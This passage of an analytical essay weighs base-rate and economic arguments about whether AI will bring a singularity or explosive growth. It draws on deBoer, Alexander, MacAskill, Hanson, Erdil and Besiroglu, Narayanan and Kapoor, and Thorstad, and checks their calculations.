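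### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky's main reply was about when the outside view works. In one experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who made no detailed plans expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another experiment, Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days early. They finished it one day early, as they said they usually did.

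Yudkowsky compared cases like a student's next essay to drawing balls from a barrel. The next essay resembles the earlier ones about as closely as they resemble one another, and the same habits produce them all. After many such essays, it makes sense to predict another like them and stop arguing. There is no similar set of past singularities to predict from.

Without a rule for choosing a reference class, people choose one that suits them, which Yudkowsky called "reference class tennis". He himself would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the start of human design, and conclude that forecasts of more of the same would look "pathetically overconservative". Hanson would group it with farming and industry, and expect the economy to double every week or two. taw would group it with apocalyptic prophecies such as the Book of Daniel. Whatever happened, whoever was right could say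 afterwards that the event had belonged in their class.

Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and make only weak, vague predictions. His objection removes one reason for confidence that nothing will happen, but it also removes Hanson's reason for expecting a doubling time of weeks, so it does not make a singularity more likely. Causal reasoning about events decades away has no long record of success either.

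### One lifetime in 300,000 years

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the essayist Freddie deBoer argued that people should stop placing their own time at the centre of history, just as Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe. He assumed that humans have existed for 250,000 years and will last another 50,000. A life of 100 years is a tiny part of that, so he thought it very unlikely that anyone's life would overlap with the most important period. He also thought people are biased towards believing their own times are special.

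DeBoer gives the share as 0.33 percent, but 100 years out of 300,000 is 0.033 percent. His calculation also leaves out the length of the important period. If that period lasts 250 years, a 100-year life overlaps with it when the birth falls within a window of about 350 years, which makes the chance 0.12 percent. Both 0.033 and 0.12 percent are small enough for his purpose.

A more serious problem is the assumption that every century is equally likely to be important. DeBoer says that the advances of roughly 1830 to 1970, such as electricity, sanitation and the germ theory of disease, mattered immensely more than the iPhone. Those 140 years are less than 0.06 percent of his 250,000 years. Someone in 1900 who followed his principle would have been almost certain, wrongly, that they did not live in such a period.

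Scott Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024) that the right way to measure history depends on the event. He accepts the calculation for asteroids because they strike at random times. The greatest playwright is equally likely to be any person ever born, and about 7 percent of those people are alive now, so there is about a 7 percent chance that the greatest playwright is among them. Great inventions are more likely when technology is advancing quickly, so he measures history by the amount of progress for inventions.

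His estimate then takes four steps:

1. World product was about $40 trillion a year when deBoer was born and is about $120 trillion now. On a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling as equal, Alexander puts about 20 percent of all economic progress within deBoer's lifetime.
2. From a graph of productivity, he judges by eye that the share is closer to 15 percent, and uses that figure.
3. Changes as large as farming or industry have happened twice, so he doubles 15 percent to get 30.
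4. He takes this as the chance of another such change in a present-day lifetime.

The first step is wrong by a factor of two or three. Growth from $40 trillion to $120 trillion is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings. If that is 20 percent of the total, there have been only about eight doublings, which takes us back only to the world economy of around 1600. That leaves out nearly all the time since the first foragers, including the whole farming transition. The second step probably has the same fault, because nobody has productivity figures for foragers. But the third step counts farming as one of the two past changes, so the measure of progress has to go back at least to the start of farming.

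The third step is only slightly off, since two chances of 15 percent give a 28 percent chance of at least one success. The fourth step assumes that the coming decades will bring as much progress as the past four did.

With a more realistic total of about 24 doublings in human history, the share in deBoer's lifetime is about 7 percent and the final answer is about 12 percent. The final answer is well below Alexander's 30 percent but hundreds of times deBoer's corrected figure.

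### Three clocks

All these calculations have the same form. Pick a clock, count how far it has run and how many transitions have happened, and estimate how far it will run in the next century. If transitions come at random at a constant rate on that clock, then

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−2*x*/*T*)

Here 2 is the number of past transitions, *T* is how far the clock has run since our species began, and *x* is how far it will run in the next hundred years.

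| Clock | Run so far (*T*) | Next century (*x*) | Chance of another transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 3,000 centuries | 1 century | 0.07% |
| People born | 117 billion | 12 billion | 19% |
| Doublings of world product | 24 | 4.3 | 30% |

The first row uses an age of 300,000 years for the species. The second treats the about 8.2 billion people alive now as 7 percent of everyone ever born, and uses an assumed average of 120 million births a year, somewhat fewer than now.

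The third row involves the most guesswork. Suppose the species began with 10,000 people who each produced $400 a year in 1990 prices, or $4 million in total. If about 8 billion people now produce $10,000 each in the same prices, world product is $80 trillion. That is 20 million times the starting figure, or about 24 doublings. At 3 percent growth, the economy will double another 4.3 times in a century.

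Errors in the prehistoric figures matter little. Starting with 100,000 people instead of 10,000 removes three doublings from history and raises the chance from 30 to about 33 percent. The rate of future growth matters more, since the chance falls to 21 percent if growth is 2 percent a year and to 11 percent if it is 1 percent.

Past transitions can also show which clock is more believable. Both began within the last 12,000 years, which is 4 percent of the calendar. If every century were equally likely to start one, the chance of both falling so late would be 0.04², or about 1 in 600. On the other clocks the timing is unremarkable. More than nine-tenths of all births, and nearly two-thirds of the doublings, came in those 12,000 years. A forecaster who began with equal trust in the three clocks should now give very little weight to the calendar. (The comparison is a little unfair, because everyone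 already knew when the transitions happened before thinking of the clocks.)

Farming and industry made the economy double faster, so counting doublings partly measures the results of the events it is supposed to predict. This method would also have given industrialisation a low probability beforehand. In 1700 there had been one transition in about 16 doublings, and world product was growing by perhaps 0.1 percent a year. The formula would therefore have given about a 1 percent chance of a transition in the century when industrialisation took off. Counting births would have given about 3 percent.

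### What two cases can support

The decimals in the table suggest far more knowledge than anyone has. Suppose transitions really do arrive at random, and that two have happened so far. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the number that one should have expected by now runs from 0.24 to 7.2. For the next century, the resulting chances are:

| Clock | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 0.07% | 0.01% to 0.24% |
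| People born | 19% | 2% to 52% |
| Doublings of world product | 30% | 4% to 72% |

These ranges assume that the clock and the count of two transitions are right, and the count is a matter of judgement. If farming was too gradual to qualify, there has been only one transition, and the chance on the last clock is 16 percent. If the count includes a third, such as the beginning of language, the chance is 41 percent. One doubtful case changes the estimate this much because the sample is so small.

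The estimates also cover any change as large as farming or industry, however long it takes. Neither past transition was fast enough to count as a singularity. A common rule for such cases comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *s* successes in *n* trials, it puts the chance of success next time at

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Neither of the two past transitions was sudden, so the rule gives a one in four chance that the next one will be. Multiplying that by the 30 percent chance of a transition in the next century gives about a 7 or 8 percent chance of a sudden one. An equally reasonable starting assumption gives one in six instead of one in four, which lowers the result to 5 percent. Neither estimate accounts for industry having spread much faster than farming, which is some reason to expect the next transition to be faster still.

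Laplace's rule can also give very poor estimates. If AI research began in 1956 and each year counts as a trial, the rule gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, looked for a better rule for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

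Davidson's rules have four inputs: the chance of success on the first trial, a number that controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, a starting date, and a definition of a trial. With his preferred setting for the second input, a first-trial chance of 1 in *X* implies about a 50 percent chance of success in the first *X* trials. After *n* failures, the chance on the next trial is then

1 / (*X* + *n*)

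For example, if *X* is 300 and 65 years have passed without success, the chance of success is 1 in 365 in the next year and about 4 percent over the next sixteen years.

To choose *X*, he considered several reference classes. Open Philanthropy mentions, among others, technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build and developments that transform work and society. He also tried three definitions of a trial, based on calendar years, the amount of research and the amount of computing power. According to the research group Epoch AI, combining these gave a central estimate of an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036. *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021), a summary, gives a 20 percent chance by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35 percent.

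Davidson deliberately left out most of what people knew about how AI works and how fast it was improving, so he meant these numbers as starting points, not complete forecasts. Creating AGI is also a different event from transforming society. But his method handles the choice of reference class better than a single analogy does, because readers can see how much each choice changes the answer.

### The most influential people ever

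In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill made a much stronger claim than deBoer's. He was responding to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who had written that we live during the hinge of history. MacAskill restated this as the claim that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. By influence he meant how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources now instead of investing them for later.

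He starts from the premise that people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. In the same way, a random person in Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of its hundred funniest people. If humanity spreads to a small fraction of the galaxy's stars, a trillion trillion people could be yet to come. The chance of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

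MacAskill considers the claim that we live at the most important moment ever "fishy" as well as unlikely. Unlikely things happen all the time, and any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is far less likely than this claim. But if the cards come out in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled them. In the same way, if an argument leads people to think that they live at the most important moment ever, they have probably made a mistake.

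MacAskill then asked how much evidence it would take to overcome such a low starting chance. He measured evidence by its Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Even if only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the starting chance is 1 in 100 million, and raising it to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A medical trial that just reaches statistical significance provides a factor of around 3. He did not see how informal arguments about future technology could provide a factor millions of times larger than that.

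Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objected that the calculation assumes humanity will survive for a very long time. Parfit had called the present decisive because humanity might not survive it. If *N* is the number of people who will live from now on, in millions, someone unsure of *N* should use the average of 1/*N*, which can be very different from 1 divided by the average of *N*.

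Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. If it is, *N* is 7,700, so this possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the average. That is thirteen orders of magnitude larger than one in a million trillion, so futures with enormous populations add almost nothing to the average.

Mogensen also found a tension with MacAskill's view that influence has been growing. MacAskill thinks it has grown because people today know much more than an educated European did in 1600, and that it will probably continue to grow. If so, people today are more influential than anyone before them. But at least 100 billion people have already lived, so by MacAskill's own method the chance of being among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000. If ordinary historical knowledge can overcome such a low starting chance, then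 low starting chances are less of an obstacle than MacAskill suggests.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to spreading the chance evenly over the future, because some decisive events, such as extinction, can happen only once, so an early one rules out all later ones. He preferred a rule like Laplace's, applied to the number of people who have lived, which gave a starting chance of about 2.5 to 5 percent for a decisive event in the next century. MacAskill replied that this rule fails for superlatives, such as being the most influential person. If there will only ever be three people, their chances of being the most influential should add up to 1, but Laplace's rule gives ½ + ⅙ + 1/12 = ¾. Ord answered that he would use the rule only where an early event prevents later ones. That condition seems to hold for extinction but not for most other superlatives.

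This dispute matters less for a technological transformation than it may seem, because many generations can live through a transformation, while only one can be the most influential of all time. If large transformations come every few thousand years, the claim that we live during one is not suspicious. A sceptic can therefore accept everything MacAskill says about the hinge of history and still have no particular estimate of how likely the singularity is.

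MacAskill has since changed his mind. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. By his informal tally, people who reasoned in detail about causes had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and progress in AI than people who relied on outside views. He wished he had kept a formal record, and acknowledged that forecasters with the best track records did not share his views. An informal tally is easily biased towards memorable successes, so this is modest evidence at best.

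### What people mean by "outside view"

The coronavirus was also not clearly a defeat for the outside view. The successful forecasters noticed in early 2020 that infections were growing exponentially and extended the curve. Many people would call that an outside view, since it relies on a past pattern.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people should stop using the term "outside view" because it had come to cover too many different methods. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but Kokotajlo had heard people apply it to extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class. One well-known model of AI progress appeared on both his list of outside views and his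 list of inside views.

Experiments support the original method. Kokotajlo objects to people using its name to lend credibility to the other methods, but not to any of the methods themselves.

A reviewer on the forum thought that a total ban went too far and that people should instead say more precisely what they mean. Kokotajlo called this moderate version very sensible but kept his own position. Another reader found the distinction useful because one group of methods is used to find patterns and the other to find mechanisms.

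His advice helps sort the arguments about a singularity. taw used a reference class, but it was made up of beliefs. The commenter who expected 3 percent growth to continue extended a trend. DeBoer had no reference class and combined a starting probability with a correction for self-importance. The planning experiments don't directly support any of these arguments, because none of the three people had a set of closely similar cases to count.

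Even a true reference class depends on a theory of what matters. *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), by an experienced forecaster, uses the example of how long Kim Jong Un will live. North Korean men live to 68 on average. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators would be a better class, and dictators of small nuclear powers better still, but Kim is the only member of that last class. The forecaster recommends combining several classes.

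A very low estimate is hard to defend when the three clocks are combined. Someone who gives 80 percent of the weight to calendar time and 10 percent to each of the others gets about a 5 percent chance for the next century, seventy times what calendar time alone gives. To get a chance below 0.1 percent, they would have to be more than 99.8 percent sure that calendar time is the right clock.

### How far new evidence should move the estimate

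Alexander points out that the chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05 percent, but that anyone who sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number. The sign is strong evidence because people rarely see it from outside the city.

The same rule applies to signs of a coming transformation. Multiplying the odds by the Bayes factor gives:

| Starting chance for the century | Bayes factor 3 | Bayes factor 10 | Bayes factor 100 |
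|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (calendar time) | 0.2% | 0.7% | 6% |
| 19% (people born) | 41% | 70% | 96% |
| 30% (doublings) | 56% | 81% | 98% |

Moderate evidence is enough to make a transformation seem likely to someone who starts from either of the other clocks, but someone who starts from the calendar can see very strong evidence and still think it unlikely. Much of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from where people start rather than how they judge the technology.

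Bayes factors are hard to estimate because they depend on how often the same signs appear when no transformation follows. Excitement about a new technology is common, so it is weak evidence. In an early version of his argument, MacAskill listed past periods that would have felt momentous at the time, including the Reformation and the two world wars. He guessed that one century in a hundred might produce strong-seeming evidence that it was the hinge of history even if it was not, so such evidence could have a Bayes factor of at most 100. Signs specific to AI could be stronger evidence if earlier inventions never showed them.

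Evidence can also lower the estimate. If a forecaster starts at 30 percent and sees evidence that is three times as likely when no transition is coming as when one is, the estimate falls to about 12 percent. Pieces of evidence count separately only if they are independent, so ten test results that all reflect the same improvement in computing may count for little more than one.

The length of the forecast matters as much as the evidence. Kling reports in *AI and the Economy* that in 2026 deBoer offered Alexander a bet that the economy would remain basically normal until February 2029. Under the terms quoted by zeshen, a LessWrong user, deBoer would win only if, among other conditions, American unemployment did not exceed 18 percent and inflation-adjusted output stayed between 30 percent below and 35 percent above its February 2026 level. Growth of 35 percent over three years is about 10.5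 percent a year, so explosive growth of 30 percent a year would far exceed the limit.

Counting doublings puts the chance of a transition starting in any given three years at about 1 percent, so the base rate strongly favours deBoer. Anyone who takes the other side must rely on evidence about AI. Alexander has a view of this kind, but his forecast in *My AI Opinions* (2026) is about a different event. He gives a 25 percent chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2034. Such an AI could exist for some time before unemployment or output left the range in the bet. A win for deBoer would be evidence against a transformation in the 2020s, but much weaker evidence against one later in the century.

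## Whether a transformation requires people to change

The sceptic's second premise, that society changes fundamentally only when human nature does, fits badly with the history of farming and industry. It might still hold for the next transformation, since people would have to pay for it, permit it and put it to use. Models of economic growth offer a way to test this, because they show what could happen while a few human traits, such as impatience, stay the same.

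### Patience and the supply of capital

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, gives human nature a precise economic role. An economy grows when people use some of their capital to make more capital instead of things to enjoy now. (Capital here means anything that helps to produce what people want, including skills.) Technology determines how well such investments pay. Human nature determines what return people demand before they will make them:

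required return = *p* + *a* × *g*

Here *p* is impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption per person, and *a* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Hanson sets *p* at 3 percent a year and *a* at 1. When he wrote, *g* was about 2 percent a year, so investors wanted a return of about 5 percent a year.

The figure for impatience rests partly on an evolutionary argument. A child shares half of a parent's genes, so natural selection should favour parents who value resources for a child a generation from now about half as much as resources for themselves today. Over a generation of 23 years, that is a discount of about 3 percent a year.

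Growth also depends on how much people save. Let *x* be saving as a share of the highest level the model allows, and *n* the growth rate of population, then about 1.4 percent. Combining Hanson's equations gives

total growth = *x* × (*p* − *n*) / (1 − *x*)

(The essay labels this growth per person, but it matches his own figures only as total growth.) As *x* approaches 100 percent, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and growth shoots up:

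| Saving as a share of its maximum | Total growth per year | Return that investors require |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (Hanson's estimate for 1995) | 3.4% | 5% |
| 80% | 6.4% | 8% |
| 90% | 14% | 16% |
| 95% | 30% | 32% |
| 99% | 158% | 160% |

Hanson concludes that the economy has a slow mode and a fast mode. In the slow mode, people save much more when the return is slightly higher, so better technology mainly raises saving. He estimates that saving rose from 34 to 68 percent of its maximum between 1825 and 1995, while the required return rose only from 3.8 to 5 percent. In the fast mode, people save nearly all they can, and growth depends on how productive their investments are.

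A few brilliant inventions would not be enough to reach the fast mode, because firms would compete away the high returns. Suppose a project would pay 30 percent a year if everyone waited until the technology was ready. Some firm will start it as soon as it pays 5 percent, to get in before its rivals. To speed up the whole economy, a technology has to improve the worst project that anyone is still willing to fund, which means improving almost every kind of investment. Free electricity is Hanson's example of a technology that would not do this. Consumers pay mostly for delivery, so even a generating cost near zero would make little difference at first.

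Hanson extended the trend in saving and guessed that the fast mode might arrive around 2150. This date is unreliable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in a published comment that it rested on three data points and a very crude fourth. He also noted that people might have saved more because plagues and greedy monarchs had become less of a threat. Hanson agreed that the extrapolation was especially problematic.

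In Hanson's model, human nature stays fixed, but the economy can still shift to a faster mode of growth. People don't have to become more patient for this to happen, because returns rise enough that even impatient people invest.

### Workers that can be built

Nearly every project uses labour, so machines that could do people's jobs might meet Hanson's condition. They would also remove the limit set by how slowly the human workforce grows. A country can build factories quickly, but raising a worker takes about twenty years, and richer people have tended to have fewer children.

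The effect shows up in a standard formula for output, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use for their simplest model:

output = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of workers and *K* is the stock of machines and buildings. If *L* is fixed, each addition to *K* helps less than the last, because there are not enough people to use the new machines. If firms can build workers too, *L* and *K* can grow together:

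| Capital multiplied by | Output, same number of workers | Output, workers multiplied equally |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 100 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 | 8 times | 1,000 times |

In the right-hand column, more output pays for more workers, who produce more output. Neither technology nor people improve in this example.

How fast the economy grows then depends on the cost of a worker. Once AI workers greatly outnumber people, Erdil and Besiroglu's result amounts to

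growth per year = 30% × *s* × (150,000 / *c*)^0.7

where *s* is the share of output that people invest and *c* is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one person's work. They assume that such a system needs as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 operations a second, and put the cost at $15,000. With a fifth of output invested, the economy would grow by 30 percent a year.

The $15,000 looks too low. It is the cost of a year of such computation with the chip's price spread over three years, but the model needs the cost of buying the capacity outright. At their own prices for chips and electricity, that is about $37,500, which lowers growth to 16 percent. This correction matters little, because hardware prices were halving roughly every two and a half years, which would close the gap in little more than three. The estimate for the brain matters more. If the brain performs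 10^16 operations a second, another estimate they consider, even the uncorrected cost rises to $150,000 and growth falls to 6 percent. The calculation also leaves out robots and the rate at which chips wear out or become obsolete. If equipment lost 30 percent of its value each year, people would have to invest about 40 percent of output to keep growth at 30 percent, which is as much as some East Asian countries have saved.

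Investors' impatience would not slow this economy's growth. At $37,500 per worker, a dollar invested in AI workers and machines produces about 80 cents of output a year. Hanson's investors would want about 19 cents if consumption were growing by 16 percent, so they would be keen to invest even after a generous allowance for worn-out chips.

Growth could be faster still if AI workers also did research. New ideas get harder to find, so doubling research effort does not double the level of technology. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that 1 percent more research eventually improves American technology by 0.32 percent. If 1 percent more workers and machines also raised output directly by 1 percent, output would rise by 1.32 percent in total, and each round of investment would pay for a larger one. Growth would keep accelerating as long as the direct gain was above 0.68 percent. This is Kremer's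 loop between people and ideas, with machines in place of the extra people.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) states the condition for such a takeoff more generally, distinguishing machines that complement workers from machines that can replace them. An excavator complements its driver, so a second excavator is useless without a second driver. As long as most machines are like this, adding more of them cannot sustain growth unless technology also makes workers more productive. If machines can replace workers easily enough, even imperfectly, investment alone can sustain growth. Growiec and Prettner expect output growth to rise towards the growth rate of computing power, which they put at 20 to 30 percent a year. They assume that energy and other hardware keep up, which is a large assumption at that speed.

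If AI workers greatly increased output, people would also have to want far more goods and services for themselves. When a country's population and output both double, nobody is richer because the new people use the extra output, but AI workers do not need houses or dinners. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that demand has plenty of room to grow, since raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its wealthiest residents would often multiply output many times without any new technology. Their reply holds for houses and medical care, but not for things that are valuable because they are scarce, such as a view of the sea.

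### Why earlier inventions did not do this

Electricity, cars, aircraft and computers did not speed up growth in the richest countries, so someone who treats AI as one more invention will start with a low estimate of its effect.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept this reasoning for inventions in general. They would not expect even cheap, working fusion reactors to cause explosive growth. But they argue that labour is different, because it is the economy's most important input and the only major one that people can't increase by investing more. Fusion would add to the supply of energy, which people can already expand, while a machine that could do almost any job would let them expand the supply of labour for the first time.

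This is a good reason to take AI out of the reference class of ordinary inventions, but only if AI can do almost any job. A program that does half of an accountant's work is much more like a spreadsheet than a new accountant.

### Tasks that stay human

People might keep doing some work because machines can't do it, because the law forbids machines to do it, or because customers want a person. Computers play chess far better than any human, but people still pay to watch human champions. Many people also prefer a human therapist or teacher.

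The economic question is how much these tasks would hold back everything else. Suppose machines make a share of tasks almost free and people move into the remaining share, *f*. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output is then multiplied by

*f*^((1 − *ρ*) / *ρ*)

where *ρ* is a negative number that describes how badly a shortage of one task holds up the others. With *ρ* = −1 and a tenth of tasks left, output rises a hundredfold. A factor of ten comes from having ten times as many people on each remaining task, and another factor of ten from the abundance of everything else. Stronger bottlenecks, such as *ρ* = −2, reduce the gain:

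| Share of tasks that stay human | Weak bottlenecks (*ρ* = −0.4) | Medium (*ρ* = −1) | Strong (*ρ* = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36,000 times | 400 times | 89 times |
| 10% | 3,200 times | 100 times | 32 times |
| 25% | 128 times | 16 times | 8 times |
| 50% | 11 times | 4 times | 3 times |

The largest numbers should not be taken literally, because the formula treats automated tasks as infinitely cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers at the time could run at most 100 million human-level workers. Their preferred values for *ρ* come partly from studies of how easily American firms replace workers with machines. Those studies cover modest changes, and nobody knows whether the same values would hold if most work were automated.

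The share of tasks that stay human is even less certain. Erdil and Besiroglu think people would insist on a human for 5 to 10 percent of present tasks, but this is a guess. People might also invent new tasks that they want other people to do. As cheap goods take up a smaller share of their spending, they may care more about live performance, personal attention and status. If half of what people value ends up depending on human effort, the table gives a gain of 3 to 11 times, which is large but could easily take several decades.

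How long a gain takes matters as much as its size. An eightfold increase over eight years is explosive growth, but over seventy years it is no faster than recent growth.

Gradual automation would also produce uneven growth. If machines took over 1 percent of present tasks every year, the early gains would be small because the remaining tasks would still limit production. The last few tasks would bring the largest gains, since automating them would remove the final bottlenecks. So if full automation is possible, decades of modest growth would be weak evidence against explosive growth later.

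### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest current case that the transformation will be slow. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They argue that even if AI keeps improving, a better model has no economic effect until companies turn it into useful products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt, and each of these steps takes time.

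Electrification is their main historical example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, a change that also required new ways of hiring, training and managing workers.

The need for safety slows change further where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours, by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by repeatedly driving and collecting data, but this took more than two decades because developers could not let them crash millions of times. Hospitals have had reason for caution too. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, learned to treat a doctor's antibiotic prescription as one of the signs. It did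 well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

Much of what a company's staff know is also unwritten, so an AI system has to learn it on the job, perhaps separately in each organisation. And when machines take over a task, it usually becomes cheap and people move on to other tasks. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, but employs 55 percent more radiologists than it did when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them.

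Narayanan and Kapoor have defended this view as AI has improved. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that even AI that improved its own design would not overcome limits outside the technology. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although better technology exists. They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new AI model overnight, but most of them will take much longer to change how they work.

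They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers in July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. But he denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and warned that the political backlash would be stronger if AI experts simply accepted that machines would do their jobs.

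The latest version of the argument treats the obstacles as things people can change. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) uses medicine as its example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. Kapoor and colleagues go further than many people by asking whether some testing could move to computer simulations and whether regulators could work differently. If such reforms succeed, the transformation speeds up.

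None of this depends on the sceptic's second premise. *AI as Normal Technology* rejects that premise in a section on why biology does not limit human ability, on the grounds that people today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but have become enormously more powerful through knowledge and tools. So the leading critics of a sudden transformation agree with the sceptic about its speed but think societies change fundamentally without any change in human nature.

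### How much delay would slow diffusion cause?

The comparison with electricity is imperfect because electric motors could not redesign a factory, retrain its workers or write its safety manual, so people had to do all of that at human speed, whereas AI that could do the work of engineers and managers might take over part of the adaptation itself. New firms could also start with AI workers and have no existing departments to reorganise. This might shorten a good deal of office work, but not a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

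Growiec and Prettner also argue that competition would push firms to stop relying on human decisions. A firm that insists on them will be slower than a rival that does not, and may have to drop the requirement or go out of business. They think this pressure would affect the whole economy, because slow human decisions would severely limit growth and someone would always stand to gain by removing them.

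However, competition can also reward caution. *AI as Normal Technology* contrasts Waymo, which introduced its self-driving cars cautiously and became the leader, with Cruise, which expanded more aggressively and lost its licence. Customers and regulators punished the less careful company. Such punishment probably works best where accidents are visible and the company responsible is easy to identify.

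Governments could slow the process for everyone, but they have found it hard to hold back very profitable technology. Britain once banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Erdil and Besiroglu recount that people smuggled out machines and plans and left illegally from the 1780s onwards, until Parliament gave up the bans in the 1840s. The comparison is imperfect because Britain wanted to keep the machines for its own use, while a government that feared AI would have to restrain its own companies as well. Military rivalry would make it reluctant to do so alone. However, advanced AI has so far needed large data centres, which are easier to monitor than workers who have memorised a design.

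Growth can be very fast by past standards even if AI spreads slowly. If AI eventually raised output a hundredfold over forty years, as long as electricity's first effects took, growth would average about 12 percent a year and the economy would double every six years. A tenfold increase over the same period would mean growth of about 6 percent a year. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of change over decades therefore counts strongly against a singularity, but much less against a transformation that one person could live through.

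### Thorstad's doubts about runaway intelligence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts a different part of the case, the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's model of such an explosion illustrates how much the idea assumes. In the model, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen months, and would become infinite at eighteen.

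Thorstad argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that there are several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Physical limits also interfere, since the transistors in the best chips were already only about ten atoms wide. And a single bottleneck can hold up an entire process. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of a program, the whole program can become at most ten times faster.

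He also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential increases in computation have produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

Defenders of an intelligence explosion have often answered such doubts poorly. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers would build proportionately more intelligent machines. His example was Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer when an average person would not have. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the pattern would last through many rounds of improvement. Turing was also unusually good at designing machines,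 which is different from being unusually intelligent.

Other parts of Thorstad's case are less secure. Whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Every 400 points of chess rating multiply the ratio of a player's expected score to a given opponent's by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. Falling research productivity also doesn't prove that progress must slow. Computer chip researchers became about eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, but chips kept improving at roughly the same rate because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad calls this growth in spending unsustainable. It probably is while the researchers are people, but copies of AI researchers could be much cheaper to add. The economic estimate of 0.32 already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, and the model still allows growth to accelerate.

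Explosive economic growth does not require the runaway intelligence that Thorstad doubts. In the model in which workers can be built, AI only has to match people and be cheap to copy. A bottleneck that limited the gain to a factor of ten would rule out Bostrom's scenario, but a tenfold increase in the world economy in just under nine years would still mean growth of about 30 percent a year. Thorstad himself distinguishes the claim he disputes from weaker economic claims, which he considers highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

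Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work. They warn against confidence either way because their models have never been tested under such conditions, and this warning deserves at least as much weight as the estimate.

### Which disagreements are about people?

Most of these disputes would remain if everyone agreed that human nature will never change:

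| Possible limit | What the disagreement is mainly about |
|---|---|
| AI can't do some essential tasks, or costs too much | Technology |
| New ideas become too hard to find | Technology and the nature of the problems |
| Energy, land and factories run short | Material conditions |
| Firms, laws and working habits adapt slowly | Ways of living |
| People want other people to do certain things | Human nature and custom |
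| Investors are impatient | Human nature |
| People refuse to accept the risk | Human nature and politics |

The largest disagreement is probably about technology. The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the whole debate depends on whether AI can learn to do everything a human can do, because there would then be no jobs left for people. That goes a little too far, since people might still pay for a human performer even if a machine could do better. But it is right about most of the economy, where people don't insist that a human do the work, such as checking an invoice.

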